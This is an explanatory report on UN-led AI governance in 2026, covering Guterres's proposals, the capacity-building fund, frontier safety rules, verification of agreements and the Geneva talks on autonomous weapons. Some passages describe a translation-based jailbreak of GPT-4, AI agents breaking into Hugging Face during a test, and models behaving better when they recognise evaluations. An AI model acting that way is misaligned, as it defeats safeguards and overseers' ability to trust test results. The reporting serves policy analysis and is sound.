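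Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told the Security Council in September 2025 that governments should invest in alternatives to ever-larger models. According to UN News, Choi argued that smaller and more adaptive systems could lower the barriers to entry. Lowering them this way would weaken the link between compute and power more than open-weight models do, because most open-weight models come from companies that already have a lot of compute and could stop releasing them.

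### Has power passed from governments to companies?

Guterres told the General Assembly that the world was seeing "an extraordinary transfer of power away from governments", as Louis reported. By 23 November he had gone further, telling a summit in Barbados that AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", according to a UN News report that allAfrica carried as *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He gave no measure for this, and it is hard to see how he could have. The colonial empires took whole continents from their inhabitants, and no AI company has done anything comparable.

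The more modest September version of the claim has some merit. Companies decide how fast to develop AI, what to test for and when to release a model. They also know far more than governments about what their systems can do. In 2019 a government that wanted to understand the most advanced AI could ask its own universities to build something similar, but few universities could do that now.

However, governments can still stop a company from doing business. In April 2025 the United States blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier American export rules. In August it agreed to allow the sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and in December it said it would let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip for a 25 percent share. Nvidia, one of the most valuable companies in the world, had to accept the government's terms. In October 2026 China proposed its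 own export controls on 23 AI technologies, with simpler licensing for open-source releases, AsiaOne reported. Governments also grant permits for data centres and power lines, and their courts can hear cases such as California's against OpenAI.

The governments of the United States and China have left most decisions to companies but could take many of them back, so "transfer" is the wrong word in their case. Both governments would need more expertise to use that power well.

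Most other governments are in a weaker position. They can fine a foreign AI company or shut it out of their markets, but they cannot order it to share its models or make Washington approve a chip sale. For them, power has moved to foreign companies and the two governments that can regulate those companies. Guterres seems to accept part of this. In allAfrica's paraphrase, he said in Barbados that the capacity to turn AI into weapons was in the hands of "two countries and a limited number of companies".

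### The Global Fund

Guterres's main proposal for countries that lack data, compute and algorithms is a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. In remarks carried by GDN Online in July, he said he had called for a $3 billion fund in February 2026. Its purpose would be "to build skills, data and affordable computing power everywhere", according to Ajker Patrika. The fund was still a proposal in late November.

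Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, and 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI, according to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports the Scientific Panel's warning that poorer countries may be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they depend on. A country that cannot inspect a system has to rely on the seller's assurance that it is safe.

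But the four American companies were on course to spend $3 billion, the size of the whole fund, roughly every day and a half in 2026. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in 2025 that a one-gigawatt data centre cost $50 billion to $60 billion, so the fund would buy about a twentieth of one. Divided among 130 developing countries, it would give each about $23 million. The fund could pay for training, local data and rented computing time, which might help a lot in a small country, but it could not change who owns the most advanced AI.

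### The Panel's brief on capacity-building

The Scientific Panel's second thematic brief, published on 22 November, gives some reason to think modest sums could still be useful. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), countries can use existing AI systems, adapt open models or build their own, and the choice should depend on the problem, the resources available and national priorities. The Panel says developers can adapt a language model at modest cost with open weights, rented compute and carefully selected local data. It also finds that investment is scarcest in data and its governance, although these have the highest reuse value. For example, a good collection of recorded and transcribed Zulu would still be useful after a new model replaced the current one.

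The *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN Innovation Network, adds that AI built for specific tasks has already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. The Panel says the wider economic gains from frontier models remain uncertain. Xinhua reports that the Panel also suggests countries taking these routes can "sidestep many AI risks", which is less convincing. A clinic that uses a small local model avoids depending on a foreign company's servers, but its computers are no safer from somebody else's rogue AI agents.

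The brief's most practical finding is that AI models perform substantially worse in many underrepresented languages, and that users can get around safety protections more easily in some languages with little digital text. allAfrica mentions African languages and Caribbean creoles among those affected. This happens because models learn less from a language with little text, and because developers do most of their safety training and testing in English and a few other large languages.

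A 2023 experiment shows how wide the safety gap can be. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong and colleagues used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translated GPT-4's answers back into English. When they tried each request in several of these languages, at least one version got a harmful answer for 79 percent of the requests, compared with fewer than 1 percent in English. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the Panel's brief suggests that developers still haven't solved the problem.

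The Panel notes that test questions written with native speakers let a country check how a model performs in its own languages. Writing these questions costs far less than building a data centre. The results also give a government without chips something to bargain with, because it can show a company where a model fails before agreeing to buy it.

### Indonesia's choice

Two articles in The Jakarta Post applied the argument about power to Indonesia, a country of more than 280 million people. *The real warning behind Guterres’ AI alarm* (Ruddyard, 2026), published two days after Guterres's address, argued that such countries must build "sovereign capability" and help shape the technology, or become "mere consumers". Febrian Ruddyard became Indonesia's deputy minister for development planning in 2024, so the argument has some official weight.

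Three weeks before the address, AMRO (2026), which monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia, made a similar case on economic grounds. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI computing, plans to build three data centres in Indonesia. AMRO doubts that this will be enough, and argues that without an urgent shift towards technology manufacturing and infrastructure, Indonesia could end up as a lucrative market while its neighbours capture most of the value.

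Both are right that a foreign data centre does not amount to national capability. It brings in some tax and a few jobs, and Indonesian law applies to the building, but CoreWeave chooses its customers and the United States decides which chips can be exported there. Manufacturing chips would be slow and very expensive. Indonesia can already take the Panel's cheaper route. In 2024 two Indonesian companies, Indosat and GoTo, released Sahabat-AI, a family of language models that builds on open-weight models from Google and Meta and also covers Javanese and Sundanese. Indonesians can keep using and improving the models they have downloaded even if Google and Meta never release another. But they would then fall further behind the most advanced models each year, unless they found another supplier or enough compute to train their own.

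## What international rules did Guterres ask for, and how could they work?

A country that imports its AI also depends on rules from abroad. In June 2026 an American export-control decision led Anthropic to switch off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and users worldwide lost access. Aerdts (2026), a state secretary at the Dutch economics ministry, confirmed to parliament that Europeans had had no say in the decision and no way to appeal it. Guterres wants governments to write the rules for frontier AI together, but he left them to decide most of the content.

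### Would any of his requests bind anyone?

None of the requests in his September address would bind a state or a company on its own.

| Request | Who would have to act | What would make it binding |
|---|---|---|
| Share information on emerging safety risks | Countries leading in AI | An agreement between them |
| Cooperate on testing and evaluation | Countries leading in AI | An agreement, plus laws giving testers access |
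| Work towards common safeguards | Countries leading in AI | National laws with the same content |
| Advance the conditions for responsible pacing | All governments | A limit that someone can measure, which he did not propose |
| Work towards an AI Risk Management Framework with credible, independent oversight | All governments | National laws, or a treaty |
| Protect children from unregulated systems | All governments | National laws, which any country can pass alone |

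The framework is the most substantial item. Guterres described its content at a summit in Barbados on 23 November. allAfrica lists shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot apply all this by themselves. He asked states to develop it within a year and called it "principles-based", according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). That usually means a text that sets aims and leaves the figures to each government. (The US standards agency has had a voluntary document of the same name since 2023, which has nothing to do with his proposal.)

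His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, was blunter about its legal force. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," Gill said in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), describing it as something countries could use to build their own safety institutions. This is hard to reconcile with "independent oversight", because an overseer without legal power to inspect companies can examine only those that volunteer.

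A text can have some force without being a treaty, though. The Financial Action Task Force, a group of governments that fights money laundering, issues non-binding recommendations. Its members review one another's laws and publish a "grey list" of countries that fall short, and banks treat those countries with more suspicion. Many governments change their laws to get off the list. An AI framework could work similarly if it included regular reviews and if investors or customers cared about the results.

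On the day of his address, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission asked for more than Guterres had, calling for mandatory testing before release. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, they also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crossed agreed thresholds. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) went further on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and called for every country to license frontier AI before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. National parliaments could pass most of these measures without waiting for the UN.

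### The safeguards that already exist

Guterres wants to move beyond promises that companies can withdraw. The best-known are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework, say what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. But each company sets its own level and can revise it when a rival gets ahead. In September 2026, American technology executives agreed to another voluntary code on AI safety at a meeting with Trump, The Express Tribune reported.

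Some governments have gone further and passed laws:

- The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.
- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models above 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.
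- China's generative AI rules of 2023 cover services for the public in mainland China, and many of these need a security assessment before launch. As Clingendael's *Trusted AI Partnerships* (2026) notes, the content must also reflect "socialist core values".
- The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024. It is the first binding international treaty on AI, but only for states that ratify it, and each may choose how to apply it to private companies.

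The laws leave large gaps between them. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations counts as a systemic risk under the EU's AI Act but falls below the threshold in California's SB 53. China's rules largely exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public, and the EU's Act mostly takes effect when a model reaches the market. Both could therefore miss an incident like the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test. SB 53 does cover activity inside companies, but its definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. An attack that hurt nobody would count only in narrow circumstances, for example if a model deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

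Under the European Act, an American developer that sells a systemic-risk model in the EU must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but it does not have to warn governments outside the EU. The laws also require different tests. Chinese assessors check the politics of a chatbot's answers as part of approving it, so a hospital in Brazil can learn little from their approval about whether the chatbot is safe. This is why Guterres keeps raising matters such as comparable evaluations and common terms, which Xinhua's Chinese service reported from Barbados. Johnson quotes him as saying in July that when countries agree on how to test systems and assign responsibility, "safety travels with the technology".

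Much of the drafting is already done. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Paula Bogantes Zamora, who is Costa Rica's technology minister, and Finlay (2026) propose that the UN assemble a common baseline from the Seoul commitments, the G7's code of conduct, the OECD's principles and the technical standards that engineers use. They also want developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. Few of these texts require such tests, so this would be the hard part to agree on.

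### Children

Guterres's demand about children needs the least international agreement. A company offering a chatbot to children in Kenya has to obey Kenyan law, regardless of relations between the United States and China.

International rules could also build on an existing treaty, the Convention on the Rights of the Child. A coalition of governments, UN agencies, companies and child welfare experts used it as a starting point in July, according to Global Issues' *New coalition puts children's rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026). Almost every country has ratified the Convention except the United States, where the most popular chatbots are made.

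His sentence about "unregulated systems" could mean that governments should keep children away from a system until a regulator has approved it, or that they should let children use it under rules. Existing laws mostly take the second approach. The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in seriously harmful ways. Since January 2026, California has required companies that run companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine.

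Strict approval would better protect children from untested products, but to comply, a company would have to check every user's age to find out who is a child. It would also do little about open models that a teenager can run on a home computer. On the day of Guterres's address, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, said in Global Issues' *‘Ask us first’* (2026) that children are "often the last to be asked for their views" about AI. Some children will want access to AI as well as protection from it.

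### What does "responsible pacing" mean?

Guterres asked governments to "advance the conditions" for responsible pacing. He did not ask them to pace AI development directly, and he set no specific limit. In Barbados he said AI models must not develop faster than "the capacity to control their safety". Governments could meet that standard by slowing AI down or by improving safety faster, so a government that only wanted to spend more on safety research could say it was doing what he asked.

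A real limit would have to be measurable. States could cap the computing power used to build a single model, or require a wait between models for outside testing. They could also ban particular abilities, however fast development moves. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including staff of leading AI companies, asked governments to agree on such "red lines" by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025).

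Guterres came closer to describing a threshold at his press conference on 16 September. Xinhua reported that he said countries needed a shared way of identifying when powerful systems "may require stronger safeguards, or additional measures". He also said the countries at the frontier of AI should make contact and agree on guardrails, to avoid a race to the bottom that might end in "a gigantic disaster at global level", according to AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026).

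### Why he thinks voluntary pauses will fail

At the same press conference, Guterres warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied. An example with invented numbers shows why he is probably right.

Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to pause or keep racing. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

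| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both prefer pausing together to racing together. But suppose neither can see what the other is doing. If B pauses, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. A does better by racing in either case. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each instead of 3.

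If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p* and the penalty is worth *F* points, racing while the other developer pauses brings 5 − *pF* points on average. Pausing is then better whenever *pF* is greater than 2. If the inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty has to exceed 4 points. If they catch nine in ten, about 2.3 is enough. Inspectors can therefore miss many cheats if the penalty is large. The same condition makes pausing better against a rival who races, because 1 − *pF* is then below zero.

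Quick detection can deter cheating even without the penalty. Suppose the payoffs are monthly and the pause lasts a year, so that two honest developers earn 36 points each. A cheat earns 5 a month until the other side notices and starts racing too, then 1 a month. If the other side notices after three months, the cheat earns 24, less than it would have earned by keeping its word. If the other side takes nine months, the cheat earns 48. The cheat comes out ahead only if it goes unnoticed for more than six months.

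The example also illustrates Guterres's other two complaints. If A and B pause in isolation while a third developer races, they may get 0 and would soon give up the pause. If only A's government enforces the penalty, B can race without penalty while A falls behind, so A would be foolish to sign.

Much of the disagreement about whether a pause can work is about the 5, which assumes that a developer who races alone comes out ahead. A developer who seriously fears losing control of its own system might value racing alone at 2, less than the 3 for a joint pause. Then A wants to pause as long as it trusts B to do so, and verification alone is enough. Trump, who sees AI as a race to be won, might value racing alone at 20, and *pF* would have to exceed 17.

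OpenAI paused its own model training after the July attack. A voluntary pause like this can give a company time to fix a fault, but it doesn't slow other companies.

### What oversight would require

Inspectors cannot examine every program called AI, so they would need a threshold for deciding which to inspect. Training compute is the usual choice because developers can estimate it in advance. Ten thousand leading chips from 2023 would need more than nine months to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Few organisations have that many chips, so most universities and start-ups would not be inspected.

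But a fixed threshold for training compute would soon be out of date, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold or add tests of what a model can do. A training threshold also doesn't address the danger of many agents working together, as hundreds did in the July attack. The rules would need a second threshold for how many agents or chips a company runs at once.

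A developer that expects to cross the threshold would notify its national regulator, which would pass the main details to an international body. The notice might give the size of the training run, the location of the chips and the tests the developer plans. This step would mostly be paperwork, since the EU already requires developers to give notice within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the EU's own threshold. The later steps matter because this one depends entirely on the developer's honesty.

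Outside evaluators would then test the model, ideally before the company uses it widely for its own work. They need more access than customers get, including versions of the model without the usual safety filters, records of how it behaved in training, and enough computing time. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied on data the company supplied. International evaluators would want more time and the right to request material the company would rather withhold.

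Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts of tests and of ordinary use and asked which was which. The best model did much better than chance, though not as well as people. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary use, and evaluators would need to monitor models there too.

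Incident reports would cover what the tests missed. Guterres wants openness about near misses as well as serious incidents, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). An AI company that expects a lawsuit after every report will tell inspectors as little as it can, so aviation is a good model. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation.

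For reports to protect anyone, countries also need people to receive them and act on them. According to Global Issues, Gill said that high-income countries have 500 computer incident response teams, while low-income countries have six.

Finally, inspectors would check compute to find developers who never sent a notice. They could keep a register that tracks advanced chips from the factory onwards and compare it with the chips they find in data centres. The few companies that make the chips would have to supply sales records. Very large data centres are hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies, although satellite images and electricity records don't show what the chips are doing.

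### What inspectors could verify now

The last problem is the hardest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues at RAND and elsewhere, identifies six largely independent ways to check whether AI work on thousands of advanced chips follows the rules, without exposing the owner's secrets. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A cheat would have to defeat several at once. But many of the devices had not yet been built or stress-tested, and the researchers thought they needed a lot more work before states could rely on them.

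Governments could start now with the human methods, along with notification, incident reports and a register of large data centres. They would then probably catch a company that secretly built an enormous new site, but would be much less likely to catch one that used an existing site for a forbidden purpose. The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions during the day and run experiments at night, and the two uses look alike from outside the building.

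A cap on very large training runs is easier to verify than a limit on using AI to do AI research. But many developers worry most about automated research, which Aguirre wants to halt. A rule strict enough to stop it would have to cover even small computing clusters. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That would include many laboratories and ordinary businesses, and it goes far beyond what Guterres has asked for.

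Penalties are more feasible than inspection, at least against companies that sell abroad. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, argued in a message to the Barbados summit that companies should have to accept safety principles to gain access to markets. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted buyers to be able to cut off a model in an emergency, and said this had "to be a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica. A large market such as the EU could insist on both conditions, though Barbados alone probably could not. The threat of lost sales would not work against a government's secret military project, which has no customers.

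### Does the Cold War comparison hold?

Guterres told leaders to treat AI as urgently as Cold War rivals treated nuclear weapons. Those rivals set up several kinds of arrangements, some of which would work much better for AI than others.

The hotline is the precedent that applies best to AI. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the following June the two governments agreed on a direct teletype link. It needed no inspectors and hardly any trust, and it gave neither side an advantage. The American proposal that Washington and Beijing notify each other of AI incidents is similar. But a president knew when his own forces had launched a missile, whereas a government may learn of a rogue agent only when a company tells it. In July the company itself was slow to notice, so an AI hotline would have to begin with companies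 detecting incidents and reporting them to their governments.

Limits on nuclear tests are a less encouraging precedent. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. In 1974 the two superpowers agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, a threshold similar to those for training compute. The treaty came into force only in 1990, after they had agreed how to verify it. A training run produces less evidence than a nuclear test because it causes no seismic waves or fallout.

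People most often mention the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, and Guterres himself once did so. Its inspectors track nuclear material, which is scarce, physical and hard to make. Advanced chips are too, so the same method might work for them. The politics are less encouraging, because the agency's inspectors mainly check that countries without nuclear weapons don't build them, and the five recognised nuclear powers accept much less scrutiny. An AI inspectorate would most need to inspect the countries that lead in frontier AI.

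A closer model is the arms treaties under which the superpowers inspected each other. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet officers watched the destruction of each other's missiles. Such agreements last only as long as both sides want them. The United States left that treaty in 2019, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

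Software is harder to control than missiles because it is easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes a terabyte and fits on a drive smaller than a phone. Inspectors can count missiles and watch a crew cut them up, but nobody can prove that a developer has deleted the last copy of a model. Rules on AI therefore have to apply before a model is trained, or control the chips that run the copies. Someone who stole a frontier model would still need many chips to run hundreds of agents at once.

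The other big difference is that AI is privately owned. Governments owned the bombs and could decide to stop testing them. To make a similar promise about AI, the US government would have to bind companies that can sue it, lobby it and move some of their work abroad.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a better precedent on this point. Under it, international inspectors visit privately owned factories, because many ingredients of nerve gas also have peaceful uses. They have made thousands of these visits, and owners can protect trade secrets by negotiating what the inspectors see. Negotiators took more than a decade to finish the treaty, whereas Guterres has asked for his framework within a year.

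## Can autonomous weapons be banned by treaty?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, about as long as the chemical weapons negotiations took. Guterres wanted them to finish a treaty by the end of 2026, but that November they could not agree to start negotiating one. A ban that the main military powers accept looks out of reach for now. The states that want a treaty could still write one without those powers, as other states did for landmines and cluster munitions.

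### What counts as an autonomous weapon?

People call several kinds of machine "killer robots", including drones that a person flies by video link. The main difference between them is whether a person or the machine chooses the target.

| Kind of weapon | Who chooses the target | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | A pilot watching video | Flies and fires as the pilot directs |
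| Drone with automated guidance | A pilot, who marks the target on a screen | Steers itself over the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link |
| Autonomous weapon | The weapon, using its sensors | Searches an area, finds something that fits a stored description and attacks it |

Someone who launches an autonomous weapon may know the area and the type of target, but not exactly what the weapon will hit or when. Some old weapons fit this description. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, circles until it detects a radar signal and then dives on the source. Many warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically. Governments that own such systems don't want to outlaw them by accident, which is one reason they have struggled to agree on a definition.

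The definitions in use also rest on different criteria. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* describes weapons that need no separate human authorisation for each attack. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots military powers stymie ban* (2021) describes weapons that select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". If a crew launches a Harpy after checking that only enemy radars are operating nearby, the weapon is autonomous under the first definition but arguably not under the second. China proposed a much narrower definition in a 2018 paper, which listed five features of these weapons, including that nobody can stop them once they start and that they extend their own abilities by learning. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so banning it would restrict China very little.

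On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). This was progress, but the text is not a treaty, and defining these weapons does not settle which of them should be illegal.

### How much human control is enough?

Military writers distinguish between a person "in the loop", who must approve each attack, and a person "on the loop", who watches and can step in. Campaigners ask for "meaningful human control", which roughly means that a person understands the system, limits where and for how long it operates, and can stop it. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve every strike.

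A person who presses the button may not be in control. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew, who had very little time to check, fired and killed both airmen.

The same problem arises with AI systems that only recommend targets. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, mentions investigative media reports that the US military is aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. At five minutes per decision, that would take 83 people working without a break, and at twenty seconds it would take six. These systems are not autonomous weapons, because a person still approves the strike, but twenty seconds is hardly enough time to do more than accept the system's recommendation.

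### What armies already use

The evidence that autonomy is militarily useful is strongest for automated guidance. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so both have fitted drones with software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. This large advantage explains why armies are moving towards autonomy whatever diplomats decide.

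Some systems have more autonomy. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal described Ukrainian units using software from the company Swarmer to fly several drones together. People chose the target area and authorised the attack, and the drones coordinated which would strike and when. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Ukraine has an interest in making Russian weapons sound alarming, though it had examined captured V2Us.

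Wreckage can show that a drone carried the computer needed to choose targets autonomously, but it rarely shows whether the software or a pilot chose the target on that flight. In the most famous case, in Libya in 2020, UN investigators reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, had pursued retreating fighters. The investigators did not establish that a drone had chosen and killed anyone on its own.

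Accounts from November 2026 are similar. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones but are not yet widespread. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that humans remain in control for now, though very remotely. It also cites a UN finding that drones caused 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026. That figure shows how much harm drones do but provides almost no evidence about autonomy, since a piloted drone can kill just as many civilians.

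In the general debate of September 2025, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said the world was living through "the most destructive arms race in human history" because it now included AI. He thought drones would soon attack infrastructure and people with no human involved, and he called for global rules on AI in weapons, which he considered as urgent as stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Ukraine's army was developing the technology, so he had better information than most speakers, but also a strong reason not to give it up alone.

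### Guterres's campaign

Guterres first called for a ban in 2018 and set the 2026 target in July 2023. The treaty he wanted would ban less than his slogans suggest. Klare and Liang (2024), in *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, quote his August 2024 report, which drew on the views of 73 states. In it, he sought to prohibit weapons that no person controls or oversees "and that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law", the body of law that limits conduct in war. Because of the word "and", the ban would not cover a weapon without human control if an army could use it lawfully. But the same report also takes a stricter position, calling the autonomous targeting of humans a moral line that nobody must cross.

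The ABC News report says that Guterres's 2026 deadline was for launching negotiations, but in May 2025 he asked for "the conclusion of a legally binding instrument by 2026" (Guterres, 2025, *Secretary-General's video message to the informal consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*). He repeated his call for a ban in that message and in his Geneva speech of July 2026. In August 2026, he made a joint appeal with Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes the warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

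In September Guterres told the General Assembly that killer robots must have no place in the future, apparently without mentioning a treaty. In November he sent a video message to the review conference in Geneva. According to Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, he urged delegates to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". He had wanted states to finish the treaty by the end of the year, which was then six weeks away.

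### Two places to negotiate

Most of the talks have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols, and its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They did agree in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people, before any army regularly used them. But no major power much wanted those lasers, whereas several want autonomous weapons. The convention's last new protocol, in 2003, dealt with clearing unexploded munitions.

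The General Assembly decides by majority. It can convene a conference to write a treaty, or adopt the text of one itself and open it for signature. In 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, the Assembly adopted the text within days by 154 votes to 3.

The Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes all members, votes first, and the full Assembly confirms the result. The figures are votes for, votes against and abstentions.

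| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |

In 2026, 163 states supported the resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The totals vary partly because some delegations miss votes. Podar (2024), in *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, attributes the rise from 161 to 166 in 2024 to five countries, including Botswana and Grenada, that had not voted yes in committee.

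States found these resolutions easy to support because they asked for little. The 2023 resolution requested a report on governments' views. India and Russia were among the five states that voted against it, and China and Israel abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). The 2024 resolution arranged informal talks in New York, which 96 states attended. The 2025 resolution did not renew those talks. It called on the parties to the weapons convention to complete their draft "with a view to future negotiation", which Stop Killer Robots notes with disappointment in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). None of the three resolutions opened treaty negotiations, so a vote of 164 to 6 does not mean 164 states are ready to sign a ban.

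### The draft text

In 2023 the parties to the convention told a group of government experts to write "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so the experts could draft rules without deciding whether the rules would be binding. The Dutch chair produced a "rolling text" and revised it after each session. In September 2025, 42 countries said the text was good enough to start negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

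The May 2025 version has two tiers. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, for example because their users cannot aim them at a specific military target or cannot anticipate and limit their effects. It would regulate the rest by requiring states to ensure "context-appropriate" human judgement and control, with measures such as limits on the types of target and on the area and length of an operation.

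These rules would probably allow a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles. They would probably prohibit a drone released over a city to attack anyone carrying a rifle, because it could not reliably distinguish a soldier from a policeman or from a fighter trying to surrender.

The first tier adds little to existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate weapons. The ICRC wants to go further and ban all autonomous weapons designed to attack people, however accurate they are. The most important choice in the negotiation is whether to include that rule, because it would outlaw weapons that armies might otherwise defend as lawful.

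The experts' last session ran from 31 August 2026 until the early hours of 5 September. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), the experts agreed on a report, including the definition, but only after the United States and Russia had weakened it considerably.

### What the November conference decided

The review conference, held every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. The previous one, in 2021, had also failed to open negotiations. In October 2026, a group of 50 states led by Ireland proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 to produce a draft protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Austria, Brazil and five other countries wanted a treaty within a year. Halfway through the conference, campaigners counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument.

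Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, NPR reported. Løvold, who works for Lex International, a legal group that campaigns for a treaty, followed the drafts. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the majority's proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats use for wording they have not agreed on. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", the phrase Guterres had used in his message, and both were gone by 3:30 a.m.

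The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. The Geneva mandate leaves open whether the instrument will be binding, and Russia or the United States can block it at any stage. The word "elaborate" matters less than the campaigners suggest. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted one five years later, but that mandate specified that the result would be a convention.

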